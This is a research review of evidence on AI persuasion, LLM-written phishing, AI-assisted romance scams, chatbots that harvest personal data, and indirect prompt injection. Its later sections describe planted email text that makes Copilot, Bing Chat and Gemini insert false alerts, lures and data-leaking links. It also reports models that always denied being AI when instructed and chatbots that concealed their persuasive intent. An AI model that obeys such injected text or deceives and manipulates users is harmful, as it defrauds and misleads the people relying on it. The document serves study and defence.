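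Scientific American reports larger shifts among about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles. The largest shifts were among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, an issue on which fewer of them may have had firm views. Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, that policy arguments worked better than arguments about a candidate's personality.

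Facts seemed to matter here too. *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts* (Petrova, 2025) reports that persuasion fell by more than half when Lin and colleagues barred the models from using facts and evidence. The models that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested the information prompt used by Hackenburg and colleagues on seven newer models, with 19,145 people. Overall, this prompt was no more persuasive than a plain instruction to persuade. When tested in November 2025, GPT-5 raised support for its side by about 20 percentage points with the plain instruction but only 11 with the information prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 did about 3 points better with the information prompt,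 a small gain given the margins of error.

Chen, Kalla and Le covered only two issues, the US minimum wage and college tuition for immigrants without legal status, so their results may not hold as widely as those from the study of 707 issues. They also suggest that barring a model from using facts may make it worse at arguing in general, in which case the election study would overstate how much facts matter. It makes sense to test a new model with several kinds of prompt, because the kind that was most persuasive with an older model may work poorly with the new one.

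In their search for persuasive techniques, they found that opinions changed most in conversations where the model urged some action, such as signing a petition. But a model may suggest a petition only once the person has started to agree, so, as with the DeepMind correlations, the urging may not have caused the change.

### Propaganda articles

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 8,221 US adults to test articles that GPT-3, a now-obsolete model from 2020, had written based on real foreign propaganda. After reading a GPT-3 article, 43.5% agreed with its main claim, compared with 24.4% of a control group that had read no article on the subject.

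A person fluent in English could make GPT-3's articles more persuasive by editing the prompt, discarding weak articles or both. Under some conditions, the articles were then as persuasive as the original propaganda. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a propagandist's style, so a sober article arguing for the same claim might have persuaded just as many people.

Researchers disagree about how much more persuasive a conversation is than a single message. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interaction nor tailoring was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. In the much larger study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by about 3 points more. The gap was similar for GPT-4.5. Even in this study,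 a short text that anyone could copy and send in bulk had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation.

### Outside the laboratory

Most of these experiments paid people to read or chat. Someone scrolling through a feed can ignore a political message, and most people do not argue about tax with a chatbot. Chen and colleagues therefore divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Laboratory studies measure only whether people accept a message once they have received it.

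Researchers estimated that persuading one voter, including the cost of reaching people, would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaign methods. But they also judged that campaigns could reach large numbers of people much more easily with ordinary methods. The estimate is based on simulations and the chatbots of early 2025.

Hackenburg and colleagues accept that people may not sustain such conversations outside a survey, but they give reasons to trust their results. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, yet the average conversation lasted seven. Weighting the sample to match the British population by age, sex and education barely changed the findings. Earlier research also suggests that effects measured on paid online workers correlate strongly with those in nationally representative samples. These points support the comparisons between prompts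 more than the size of the effects, because even a representative survey doesn't show how people behave outside one.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which researchers built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 people to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot spent eight weeks covertly trying to shift some users' views on universal basic income. At the end, some users of an unmodified chatbot had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

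The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the single open conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. If it were 30 points on a scale from 0 to 100, the effects would be about 1 point and 11 points. The researchers' explanation is that conversations that give a chatbot a chance to persuade rarely arise naturally, which would mean that users of the service were not especially hard to persuade.

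This is good evidence that laboratory figures greatly overstate what a hidden campaign inside a general-purpose chatbot would achieve. It is weaker evidence about an operator who can start the conversation or about posts in a feed, and it covers only one issue.

Laboratory studies could also understate how well covert persuasion works, because participants sometimes know what the model is trying to do. Participants in the election study knew this, according to Nature Asia (2025). *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in which some saw the chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal its goal. Disclosing that intent made the chatbot less persuasive.

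Hiding the intent to persuade can make a chatbot less persuasive, at least in shopping. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested a chatbot that promoted sponsored products. When the researchers told it to conceal its persuasive intent, 40.7% of participants chose a sponsored product, compared with 55.5% when it promoted the products openly, with a "Sponsored" label and a warning beforehand. Presumably, a chatbot that has to seem impartial can't promote products as strongly.

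### How long the effects last

Part of the effect lasts at least a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the original shift remained. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the shift in the election study remained after a month.

Chen and colleagues followed people for five weeks after they discussed immigration with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The effect on their opinions fell from 0.36 to 0.21 points on a five-point scale. A video of a teacher making the same case had almost the same effect at both times (0.35 and 0.20 points), which suggests that changes of opinion caused by a chatbot fade about as fast as those caused by a person.

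Akbulut and colleagues measured beliefs only in the same session as the conversation, and none of the longer studies compared manipulative arguments with honest ones. It is therefore unknown whether beliefs adopted out of guilt or fear fade sooner than beliefs based on good evidence.

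## Does AI-written phishing get more people to click?

Generic phishing emails written by language models get about as many clicks as generic ones written by competent people. Click rates rise when a model also researches each recipient and tailors the email to them, which takes a person several minutes per target.

Few researchers have measured this, partly because it means deceiving people. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), for example, describes a study in which volunteers rated emails instead of the emails being sent to their targets, which would have raised serious ethical concerns.

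### Four kinds of email at one university

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) tested 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany during the university's regular phishing training. Web searches for their email addresses found public information, such as a staff page, for 4,010 of them. The researchers sent tailored emails only to people in this group.

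Software downloaded the top five search results for each person. Small open-weight models then summarised the information about the person, chose a plausible sender from a list of invented ones and wrote an email. Most of the emails were about university business, such as conferences and seminars. The researchers read all the emails before sending them and removed four as inappropriate.

For comparison, a senior security researcher wrote tailored emails to 100 people chosen at random from the same group, using the same kind of information. For each person, the researcher spent five minutes on the web pages and two minutes writing. Other employees received either a generic password-reset message adapted from the university's earlier training or a generic survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

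| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicks | Reported click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, by a person | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, by a model | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Tailored, by a model | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Tailored, by a person | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The two generic emails had a combined click rate of 3.9%. The 10.0% click rate is a share of emails sent. It would be 10.4% as a share of emails delivered, which is how the other rates are calculated.

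The paper describes the effect of automatic tailoring as almost a tripling. *AI Goes Phishing*, a statement from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where two of the researchers work, puts it at 2.4 times, which fits a comparison with the human-written generic email alone (10.0 ÷ 4.1).

Both figures probably overstate the effect, because they compare different groups of people. Most recipients of generic emails had no public information online, and those people clicked less. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have public information. Of the 547 emails that arrived, 32 (5.9%) got a click, compared with 3.6% among people without such information. Against this fairer baseline, tailoring multiplied the click rate by about 1.8, with a rough margin of error from 1.2 to 2.5.

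Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the personal facts, because the emails also differed in subject. An academic might click on a conference invitation with no personal details but ignore a password reset that uses their full name. A cleaner test would compare the same invitation with and without the facts.

Czybik and colleagues consider their rates a lower bound for real attacks. A week before the first emails, the university had warned everyone about a phishing exercise and told them to delete anything suspicious. The models were also weaker than the leading commercial ones. The university did let the emails past its spam filter, but this probably made little difference, since the filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it.

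These conditions applied to all four kinds of email, so they affect the click rates more than the comparison between the four kinds. The rates also vary between exercises. In 2024, two password-themed emails at the same university had click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%.

### More public information, fewer clicks

The researchers split the recipients of automatically tailored emails into three groups by the length of the profile the model had written about them. The people with the longest profiles clicked least. The table compares them with people who had similar profiles but received a generic email. The generic rates combine the study's counts for both generic emails.

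| Length of profile | Generic email | Email tailored by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 5.5% | 12.7% |
| Medium | 6.6% | 12.1% |
| Long | 5.5% | 6.3% |

Tailoring roughly doubled the click rate for people with short or medium profiles and barely changed it for people with long ones. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the model paraphrased more when it had more material, leaving fewer recognisable details in the email. Their measurements only weakly support this. The typical email reused 17% of the words in a long profile, compared with 18% for shorter ones, a difference too small to explain why clicks halved.

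Another possibility is that people with a large online presence are more wary. They clicked on generic emails about as often as everyone else, which counts against this, but there were only 10 such clicks. They may also be wary of conference invitations in particular, if they receive many.

The human writer's results suggest that the model used its information poorly. Spending two minutes per email, this person got clicks from 24 of 99 people, or 24%, and the true rate is plausibly between 17% and 34%. Even 17% is above the model's 10%. But this was only one writer, an expert in phishing, and a less skilled writer might have done no better than the model.

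### Why another experiment found 54%

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) found much higher click rates in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*. They randomly divided 101 people into four groups and sent each person one kind of email. They used two models from 2024, GPT-4o to research recipients and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write emails.

| Email | Click rate |
|---|---|
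| Control, adapted from real spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by models | 54% |
| Researched and written by models, then checked by people | 56% |

One reason for the high rates is how participants were recruited. They were mostly from universities and had volunteered in return for a $5 gift card or donation. They had stated their affiliation and field of work and expected emails based on those answers, which the researchers described as targeted marketing, so they had a reason to open them. The Braunschweig employees, by contrast, had just been told to delete suspicious emails.

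The sign-up answers also helped the software find the right person, even when the name was common. The software produced an accurate and sufficiently detailed profile in 88% of cases.

The control email advertised a research workshop for a fee. The researchers had toned down its wording until ordinary email programs accepted it. It still got about three times the click rate of the generic emails in Braunschweig, which suggests these volunteers were generally more likely to click.

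The groups were also small, with 24 to 26 people each. The click rate could plausibly be from 35% to 71% for the automated emails and from 4% to 29% for the control email. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the tailored emails got more clicks than the control, but it can't show how many more.

The tie at 54% also doesn't show that a model tailors emails as well as an expert. The experts wrote one email for their whole group, offering a place on a research project that would suit many disciplines, and personalized it only with the recipient's name. The models' emails could mention someone's own projects. In this group of students and researchers, a well-chosen general offer did as well as individual tailoring. The experimenters expect such an email to do worse with a more mixed group.

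A formatting mistake may also have raised the experts' click rate. In 11 of their 24 emails, the link covered a large block of text instead of a few words. Eight of the 11 people who got those emails clicked, compared with 5 of the other 13, though with so few people the difference could be due to chance.

Human checking made no visible difference. The click percentages correspond to 14 clicks in each of the two groups that received emails written by models. People edited the text of 48% of the emails in the last group, mostly by changing a word or two.

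Heiding also led an earlier experiment with 112 participants, *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024). Czybik and colleagues report click rates of up to 44% for its GPT-4 emails and up to 79% for emails by people who used psychological techniques. Both experiments were small and they used different emails, so the tie in the later one is only weak evidence that models had caught up.

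Most of this research took place at universities. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), one of the exceptions, describes a test on 108 older volunteers in California. Some of them clicked, but models wrote all the emails, so the test can't show whether emails written by people would have been more effective.

### Which personal details help

*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 180 working adults in the United States to find out how much detail matters in a phishing email. Each participant described their job, and GPT-4o used the answers to write eight phishing emails, two at each of four levels of detail. Participants knew the emails were simulations. They rated how convincing each one was and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

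| What the model knew | Average rating (0–100) | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a colleague's name and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Only the most detailed level clearly increased the share of people who would open the link. Much of that gain may come from mentioning the colleague. At this level, 300 of the 358 emails came from an invented person who mentioned the colleague, and participants would have opened the link in 47% of them. For the other 58 emails, the rate calculated from the published figures is 21%. But the model chose the sender, so the two groups of emails may have differed in other ways too.

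The percentages are weak evidence of how people treat real email, because participants were told they were reading phishing emails and may have answered differently from how they would act at work. There were also no genuine emails among the fakes. The study is more useful for its comparison of levels and for the reasons people gave. Francia and colleagues sorted the written explanations by theme and by whether the feature mentioned had made the email more convincing or more suspicious.

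| Feature of the email | More convincing | More suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Personal or work details | 220 | 109 |
| Offer of a benefit or reward | 72 | 23 |
| Urgency or pressure | 43 | 39 |
| Tone, clarity and formatting | 152 | 174 |
| Apparent sender | 61 | 84 |
| Requested action | 38 | 123 |
| Use of email rather than another channel | 4 | 58 |

Personal details helped twice as often as they hurt, and they usually hurt when they were wrong or vague. One participant noticed that an email mentioned lesson plans, which weren't part of their job. Others said a colleague would have used Microsoft Teams or the phone instead of emailing. An attacker can learn someone's job title from a staff page, but can rarely learn there how their office communicates.

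Detail also affected what people did when they would not open the link. Among these responses, reporting the email fell from 37% at the lowest level of detail to 28% at the highest, while deleting it rose from 14% to 20%. If the same happens at work, a security team would receive fewer warnings about the most carefully tailored emails.

### The story matters more than the writer

An older field experiment, *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024), compared human and model writers more directly by sending phishing emails to 9,129 employees of a large American university. Lateral phishing emails come from an account inside the organisation that an attacker has taken over, so the sender's address is genuine.

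A communications professional and GPT-4, now an old model, each wrote three emails from the same instructions. The researchers then slightly adjusted the professional's emails to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, urgency and personalisation.

| Story | Click rate, written by a person | Click rate, written by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| A supervisor asks for details about professional development | 21.7% | 21.3% |
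| The university offers eyewear for a solar eclipse | 6.7% | 10.3% |
| An unknown colleague offers a remote job | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| All three | 10.9% | 12.2% |

Click rates varied by up to 17 percentage points between stories, but by less than 4 between writers. GPT-4 did significantly better only with the eclipse email. Each writer produced only one email per story, so that result may reflect a good draft rather than a general advantage. The overall difference of 1.2 points falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

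If the choice of story alone can more than quadruple the click rate, some of the apparent benefit of tailoring in the Braunschweig experiment could have come from offering academics a conference instead of a password reset. For an attacker, though, choosing a suitable story for each person is part of tailoring, and the software did that automatically.

### What 200 extra clicks cost

Czybik and colleagues say that an attacker could send tailored emails to all 3,310 recipients for $150. A 10.0% click rate would give about 331 clicks, compared with about 129 at the 3.9% baseline. The attacker would gain about 200 clicks, at roughly 75 cents per extra click. With the fairer baseline of 5.9%, the gain would be about 136 clicks, at just over a dollar each.

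The paper also gives a cost of $0.03 per email. At that rate, 3,310 emails would cost only about $99. The $0.03 comes from an itemised estimate for 4,010 people: $20 for web searches and about $100 to rent a graphics processor for 50.5 hours. The paper doesn't explain why the total for fewer people is higher. Neither figure includes the work of building the software.

Writing 3,310 emails by hand at seven minutes each would take about 386 hours and, if the human writer's click rate stayed the same, bring about 800 clicks. Automation is therefore better suited to reaching many people with little work. An attacker with a few valuable targets would still have done better to write the emails by hand, at least with the models in this experiment.

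Clicking a phishing link usually only opens a web page. To steal an account, the attacker typically still needs the person to enter a password, and may then have to get past a second login check. Czybik and colleagues measured only clicks, but Bethany and colleagues also recorded whether people entered data on the page. Of the 1,052 people who clicked, 463 (44%) entered data. The share was about 50% for the supervisor's request and 23% for the job offer, so the story affected this step too.

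If 44% of the 200 extra clicks led to someone entering data, that would be about 88 more people. The true number could be quite different because the emails in the American experiment came from trusted internal addresses.

Heiding and colleagues modelled the profit per phishing email as the click rate times the share of clicks that lead to a payment times the average payment, minus the cost of the email. They assumed an average payment of $136 and a cost of about 9 cents per email, which includes a minute of labour at the average global wage. They estimated that building the software costs another $16,120.

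The researchers had no good data on how many clicks lead to a payment, so they used conversion rates from legitimate online marketing, which range from 0.6% to 7.9% with a median of 2.35%. At the median rate and their 54% click rate, each email would earn about $1.72 and cost 9 cents. The attacker would have to send about 9,900 emails to recover the cost of the software.

This result depends heavily on the click rate. The last column below repeats the calculation with the 10% from Braunschweig.

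| Share of clicks that lead to a payment | Emails needed to break even at a 54% click rate | Emails needed at a 10% click rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9% | 2,832 | about 16,300 |
| 2.35% | 9,878 | about 69,500 |
| 0.6% | 45,860 | Never |

At the lowest payment rate and a 10% click rate, the attacker loses a fraction of a cent per email. Heiding and colleagues conclude that automation can make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable, but that figure uses click rates from volunteers who expected relevant emails. The calculation could also understate some attackers' profits. Criminals who share software would avoid most of the initial cost, and access to a company's payment system could be worth far more than $136.

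### Fluent writing and personal facts

Neither field experiment found a clear overall advantage for models in writing generic emails. But both compared them with good human writing, one with a communications professional's work and the other with an established training template. Neither included a fraudster who writes the victim's language badly and so presumably has the most to gain from a fluent model. Some of the people who entered data in the American experiment said they had checked the email for typos and other errors, a check that any fluent email would pass.

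When people explained their reactions to phishing emails, they cited relevance and trust more than pressure. Bethany and colleagues asked 34 of the people who had entered data to rate their reasons from 1 to 5. The internal address scored 4.77 as a reason for trusting the email, and the email's relevance scored 4.35 as a reason for acting on it. Urgency scored only 3.43, even though the instructions for every email required it. In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, about 40% of the people who explained their reaction to a model's email said that personalisation had made them trust it more. About 20% said this about the experts' email, and nobody said it about the control.

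In Braunschweig, the few recipients of emails tailored by a language model who answered a survey also said they felt little pressure to click. Such emails persuade by looking like part of the recipient's normal work, so counting manipulative cues could miss many of them.

Personal facts are the more likely source of the extra clicks, if they are correct and the writer uses them well. With the same kind of information, the human writer's rate was 24% and the model's was 10%, so the model had considerable room to improve. All of these experiments used models released by early 2025, and today's models are much more capable. In a small trial, Czybik and colleagues found that ChatGPT wrote better profiles than their own models, but they did not test whether those profiles led to more clicks.

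## What changes when the fraud is a conversation?

The sender of a phishing email relies on facts gathered beforehand and gets one chance to persuade the victim. In a conversation, the victim supplies the personal facts, and the fraudster can adjust each message to the last reply. The fraudster can also spend weeks on small talk before asking for anything, so that the request seems to come from a friend.

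A conversation also lets the fraudster answer doubts as they arise, whereas the writer of an email has to guess them in advance. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, quote a victim who had long refused to invest because it seemed risky. The scammer praised this caution and apologised for any discomfort. He then suggested that the victim help manage his account instead, and said that earning just a little would be fine. The victim gradually gave in.

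This kind of attention takes a lot of labour. Workers in such scams may manage dozens of chats at once, and a language model could help each of them handle more, or could replace some of them.

### Inside romance-baiting scams

The victim had fallen for *romance-baiting*, a fraud in which someone builds a romance or close friendship by text and then steers the victim to a fake investment platform. Criminal groups run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, often with trafficked workers. The workers message large numbers of strangers and drop those who seem poor or sceptical. They spend weeks or months gaining the trust of the rest, then pass them to senior staff, who press them to invest.

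Gressel and colleagues interviewed five victims and 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

According to the paper, 87% of the labour in these scams is routine conversation that a model could take over. The figure is the share of staff who worked on finding victims and gaining their trust in one division of about 300 people in Myanmar. Other operations may divide the work differently, and some of what these workers do, such as setting up social media accounts, isn't conversation.

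From late 2024, the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 insiders they interviewed in this period said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to polish the tone of messages, translate them and draft replies from the chat history. Fewer than 35% described newer practices, including small trials in which one worker used a model to answer several victims at once.

Nobody described a model that ran the whole trust-building stage by itself. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than a commercial model. That could change quickly if models keep getting cheaper.

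The researchers recruited their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, so the 34 answers show that these people's workplaces regularly used ChatGPT, but not how common it is across the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic have also found romance scammers using their models.

### A week with a person and a model

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether a model could gain people's trust as well as a person could. For seven days, 22 participants each chatted with two partners on WhatsApp, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. They believed both partners were people, but one was a system built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are now old models. Additional software summarised the previous days' chats for the model and restarted conversations that had lapsed.

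Both partners followed a week-long plan based on scammers' training material, but offered friendship rather than romance. Participants then rated how much they trusted each partner. The model scored higher overall, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.007). It did better on emotional trust, such as feeling able to confide in the partner, but its lead on reliability, such as keeping promises, was not statistically significant.

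On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The model persuaded about ten participants (46%) and the person about four (18%). The probability of a gap this large arising by chance depends on how many people installed both apps, which the paper doesn't report. It would be about 3% if all four who agreed to the person's request also agreed to the model's, and about 18% if none of them did.

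The requests also differed. The person recommended a puzzle app, while the model recommended a productivity app that it had described two days earlier as a project it was helping a friend with. Some participants may have found the productivity app more useful or the story behind it more natural.

The human partners were novices with six hours of training. Gressel and colleagues point out that these novices lacked the months of practice that real scammers have and the desperation of people forced to do this work. The experiment therefore can't show that a model would do better than an experienced scammer.

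The study also left out much of what makes the fraud difficult. Participants had agreed to chat every day, and both partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, whereas a scammer has to get a stranger to reply. Installing an app is a much smaller commitment than investing savings. Another 10 people started the study but withdrew, for reasons the researchers say were unrelated to it.

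Perhaps the most useful finding is that participants said they liked the model because it was attentive and always pleasant. One called the conversations "almost addictive". They sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the model and the rest to the person. A worker with dozens of other chats would struggle to give each victim that much attention, but software can give it to many people at once, as long as someone pays for the computing.

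A few participants briefly suspected that the model was an AI, but nearly all of them concluded that it was human. The researchers had instructed it to deny being an AI. They tested this instruction separately on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 by asking each model five blunt questions about whether it was an AI, 20 times each. None of the models ever admitted it, so participants could not have protected themselves by asking.

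When told that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly guessed which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. But people may also find it easier to choose between two partners than to suspect one unprompted. If so, a warning that a new online friend could be a machine might help, although a real victim would have no human partner for comparison.

### Why single messages give little away

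The trust-building stage contains little that a filter would flag as fraud. Gressel and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to write 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations that stopped before any request for money. They ran each message through three filters that developers use to catch harmful text. For comparison, they did the same with other kinds of scam and with ordinary chats.

| Conversations flagged | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
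|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online shopping scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The researchers found that every romance-baiting flag behind the 18.8% was a false alarm. One filter, for example, had classed a line of friendly teasing as harassment. Llama Guard caught most of the tax scams, which used urgent and threatening language. The romance-baiting conversations gave it no such language to detect, because the messages were mostly kind.

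These conversations were synthetic, although experts in this type of fraud reviewed 40% of them for realism. The OpenAI and Google filters screen mainly for abusive language, so they missed every kind of scam. The test is therefore stronger evidence against judging messages one at a time than against automatic detection in general. A program that followed the whole conversation could check for sudden intimacy followed by talk of investments.

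### Chatbots that collect personal facts

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that they had to learn a new contact's age, job, hobbies and investment experience within the first few conversations so their team could decide whether to continue. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested how well chatbots collect such facts from people who know they are talking to a machine.

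They randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, which combined four system prompts with three open-weight models, all from 2024 or earlier. Participants knew only that the study was about their experience with a chatbot, and they could discuss anything they liked. A *benign* chatbot simply made conversation. The other three had instructions to draw out personal information:

| Chatbot | Instructions | Information collected | Reaction |
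|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Make conversation | Very little | Few reports of giving false details |
| Direct | Ask openly for personal details in every exchange | The most, about equal to user-benefit | Discomfort in 33.6% of conversations; many false details |
| User-benefit | Answer the user's question, then ask | The most, about equal to direct | Discomfort in 19% of conversations; many false details |
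| Reciprocal | Answer, offer sympathy and other people's stories, then ask | Less than direct and user-benefit, much more than benign | No reports of discomfort; few false details |

People rated the direct and user-benefit chatbots' questions as excessive, less relevant and less justified, and one said, "I felt like I was being interrogated." But most still answered. More than 90% of the people who talked to one of the three malicious chatbots disclosed something personal, compared with 24% of those given a form that invited them to share details for a more personalised chat.

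The reciprocal chatbot overcame people's caution more often. They trusted it about as much as the benign one and found its questions about as relevant, although a few thought its stories about other people seemed artificial. It did not rely on fear, guilt or urgency, so someone counting the eight manipulative cues could miss it. It also assured people of confidentiality, which would be a lie in a real attack.

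Zhan and colleagues checked some answers against details the recruitment service already held and confirmed 40 cases of false information. Of these, 33 came from people who had talked to the direct or user-benefit chatbots, 4 from the reciprocal group and 3 from the benign group.

The researchers call reciprocity the "clear winner" because it drew out fairly truthful information without arousing much suspicion. That makes sense for a fraudster who wants to keep the conversation going. But they did not compare how many true facts each strategy collected, so the direct chatbot may still have gathered more. Suspicion may not matter much to someone who wants as many names and addresses as possible from a single chat.

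The direct and user-benefit chatbots may have got similar results partly because they behaved similarly. Without being instructed to, the direct chatbot answered the user's question before asking for anything in 54.1% of its conversations.

The choice of model mattered too. Llama 3 70B, the largest of the three, collected the most information. Mistral 7B, one of the two small models, collected the least, partly because it often stopped asking after the first two or three exchanges. A newer model that follows its system prompt more consistently might therefore collect more, but it could also put people off, since users of the largest model complained that it asked several questions at once.

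Each participant had only one session, so the study can't show whether people would grow more open or more wary over several days. Some may have been less careful because a university ran the study. But many gave the chatbot false answers about details the recruitment service already had correctly on file, which suggests they were protecting themselves much as they would elsewhere.

### When an honest assistant deceives its user

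The chatbots in that study served whoever wrote their system prompts. A fraudster can also use prompt injection to reach people through an honest company's assistant. For example, if a user asks for a summary of an email, an instruction planted in the email can put the fraudster's message into the reply. The user then reads the message in the assistant's usual style, from a source they have chosen to trust.

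Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced this attack as *indirect prompt injection*. They tested it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4, and on simple applications of their own. In one test, the planted text instructed the assistant to learn the user's real name but didn't specify how. A researcher playing the user asked about the weather. The assistant answered, asked about the user's plans and work, and learned that the user was a journalist. Once it had a name, it presented a link as a way to meet other journalists and activists.

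In another test, the planted text told the assistant to convince the user that they had won a gift card, and the assistant added a time limit without being told to. This resembles non-explicit steering in the Google DeepMind experiments, where a model given only a hidden goal sometimes used manipulative cues. The researchers who planted the text played the victims themselves, so their tests show what the assistant would write, not whether anyone would believe it.

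Microsoft fixed a flaw of this kind in its Copilot assistant in early 2026. The security company Permiso, which sells protection for AI systems and so benefits from concern about them, describes the flaw in *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*. Text planted in an email could make Copilot end its summary with a false security alert and a link. Copilot in Outlook often ignored the planted text or refused to summarise the email, while Copilot in Teams was the most likely to include the alert. In some tests, Copilot also put content from the user's recent internal messages into the link, so clicking it could have sent that content to the attacker.

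Permiso reported the problem on 23 January 2026. Microsoft reproduced it within five days and traced it partly to the way some applications displayed content and handled links. It began releasing fixes in February and finished on 11 March, almost seven weeks after the report. In the vulnerability record published by GCVE (2026), an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, dated 16 March, lists exploitation as "none".

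A Permiso researcher told Underhill (2026) that people have learned to distrust suspicious emails but not AI summaries of them (*Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot*). That is plausible, but Permiso's account doesn't include a test on ordinary users. An experiment could show people the same false alert in an email and in an AI summary of one, and compare the click rates.

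The fix did not end the wider problem, because models still receive instructions and other text as one sequence of tokens. *Hackers Can Hide Malicious Code in Gemini's Email Summaries* (Johnivan, 2025) had already described a similar flaw in Google's assistant, though according to Tom's Guide, Google had no evidence of its use in a real attack. The Next Web describes three other prompt-injection flaws in Microsoft's assistants, and *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports three more attack methods in December. Attackers could use these mainly to steal data rather than to deceive the user.

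Criminals have since tried the deceptive version. In October 2026, the email security company Barracuda, which sells defences against such attacks, described a phishing campaign that targeted both recipients and their AI assistants. If a recipient overlooked the email, text planted in it could make the assistant present it as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, according to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026).

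Ordinary businesses use planted instructions too. Microsoft (2026) found more than 50 of them, from 31 companies in 14 industries, hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on the web. Clicking one could add a lasting instruction to the assistant's memory to treat the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Someone who later asks the assistant to suggest a product could get a biased answer without knowing that the button influenced it.

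## What does the ability to write in bulk add?

Writing in bulk lowers the cost of each text, supplies many different wordings of one message, and can make a view seem more common than it is. The savings can be large for an operator who used to pay writers, but making text cheaper doesn't get more people to read it. Bulk text seems most likely to matter where somebody has to read it or treats it as a measure of opinion, as officials do in a public consultation.

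### What one usable text costs

A propagandist who uses a language model has to pay for the drafts, and usually also for a person to read them and reject the bad ones. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, modelled these costs for short social media posts. Suppose that a draft costs *c*, checking it costs *r*, and a share *p* of the drafts is usable. One usable text takes 1/*p* drafts on average, so it costs:

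(*c* + *r*) / *p*

If a person would charge *h* to write the same text, the model is cheaper whenever *p* is greater than (*c* + *r*) / *h*.

Suppose an online garden shop needs descriptions of its plants, and a copywriter charges $2 for each. A model's draft costs 2 cents, and an employee's time to check it costs 38 cents. If half the drafts are usable, each usable description costs $0.40 ÷ 0.5, or 80 cents. The shop breaks even when $0.40 ÷ $2, or 20%, of the drafts are usable, so it saves money even if the employee throws away three out of four.

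Musser took the human costs from job advertisements and news reports about Russian propaganda outfits, which paid $1.41 to $9.53 an hour for 5 to 25 posts an hour. On average, a human-written post cost $0.44. Musser had no figures on how quickly propagandists check drafts, so he borrowed a range from studies of programmers who use AI and assumed that checking is 2 to 10 times as fast as writing.

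With these figures, a model would become worthwhile once about 25% of its drafts were usable, with a 95% range of 12% to 51%. If 75% were usable, an operator would save about $3 million over 10 million posts, with a range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. Musser estimates from Twitter's published data that networks of accounts linked to Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had each already posted more than 10 million times by the end of 2021.

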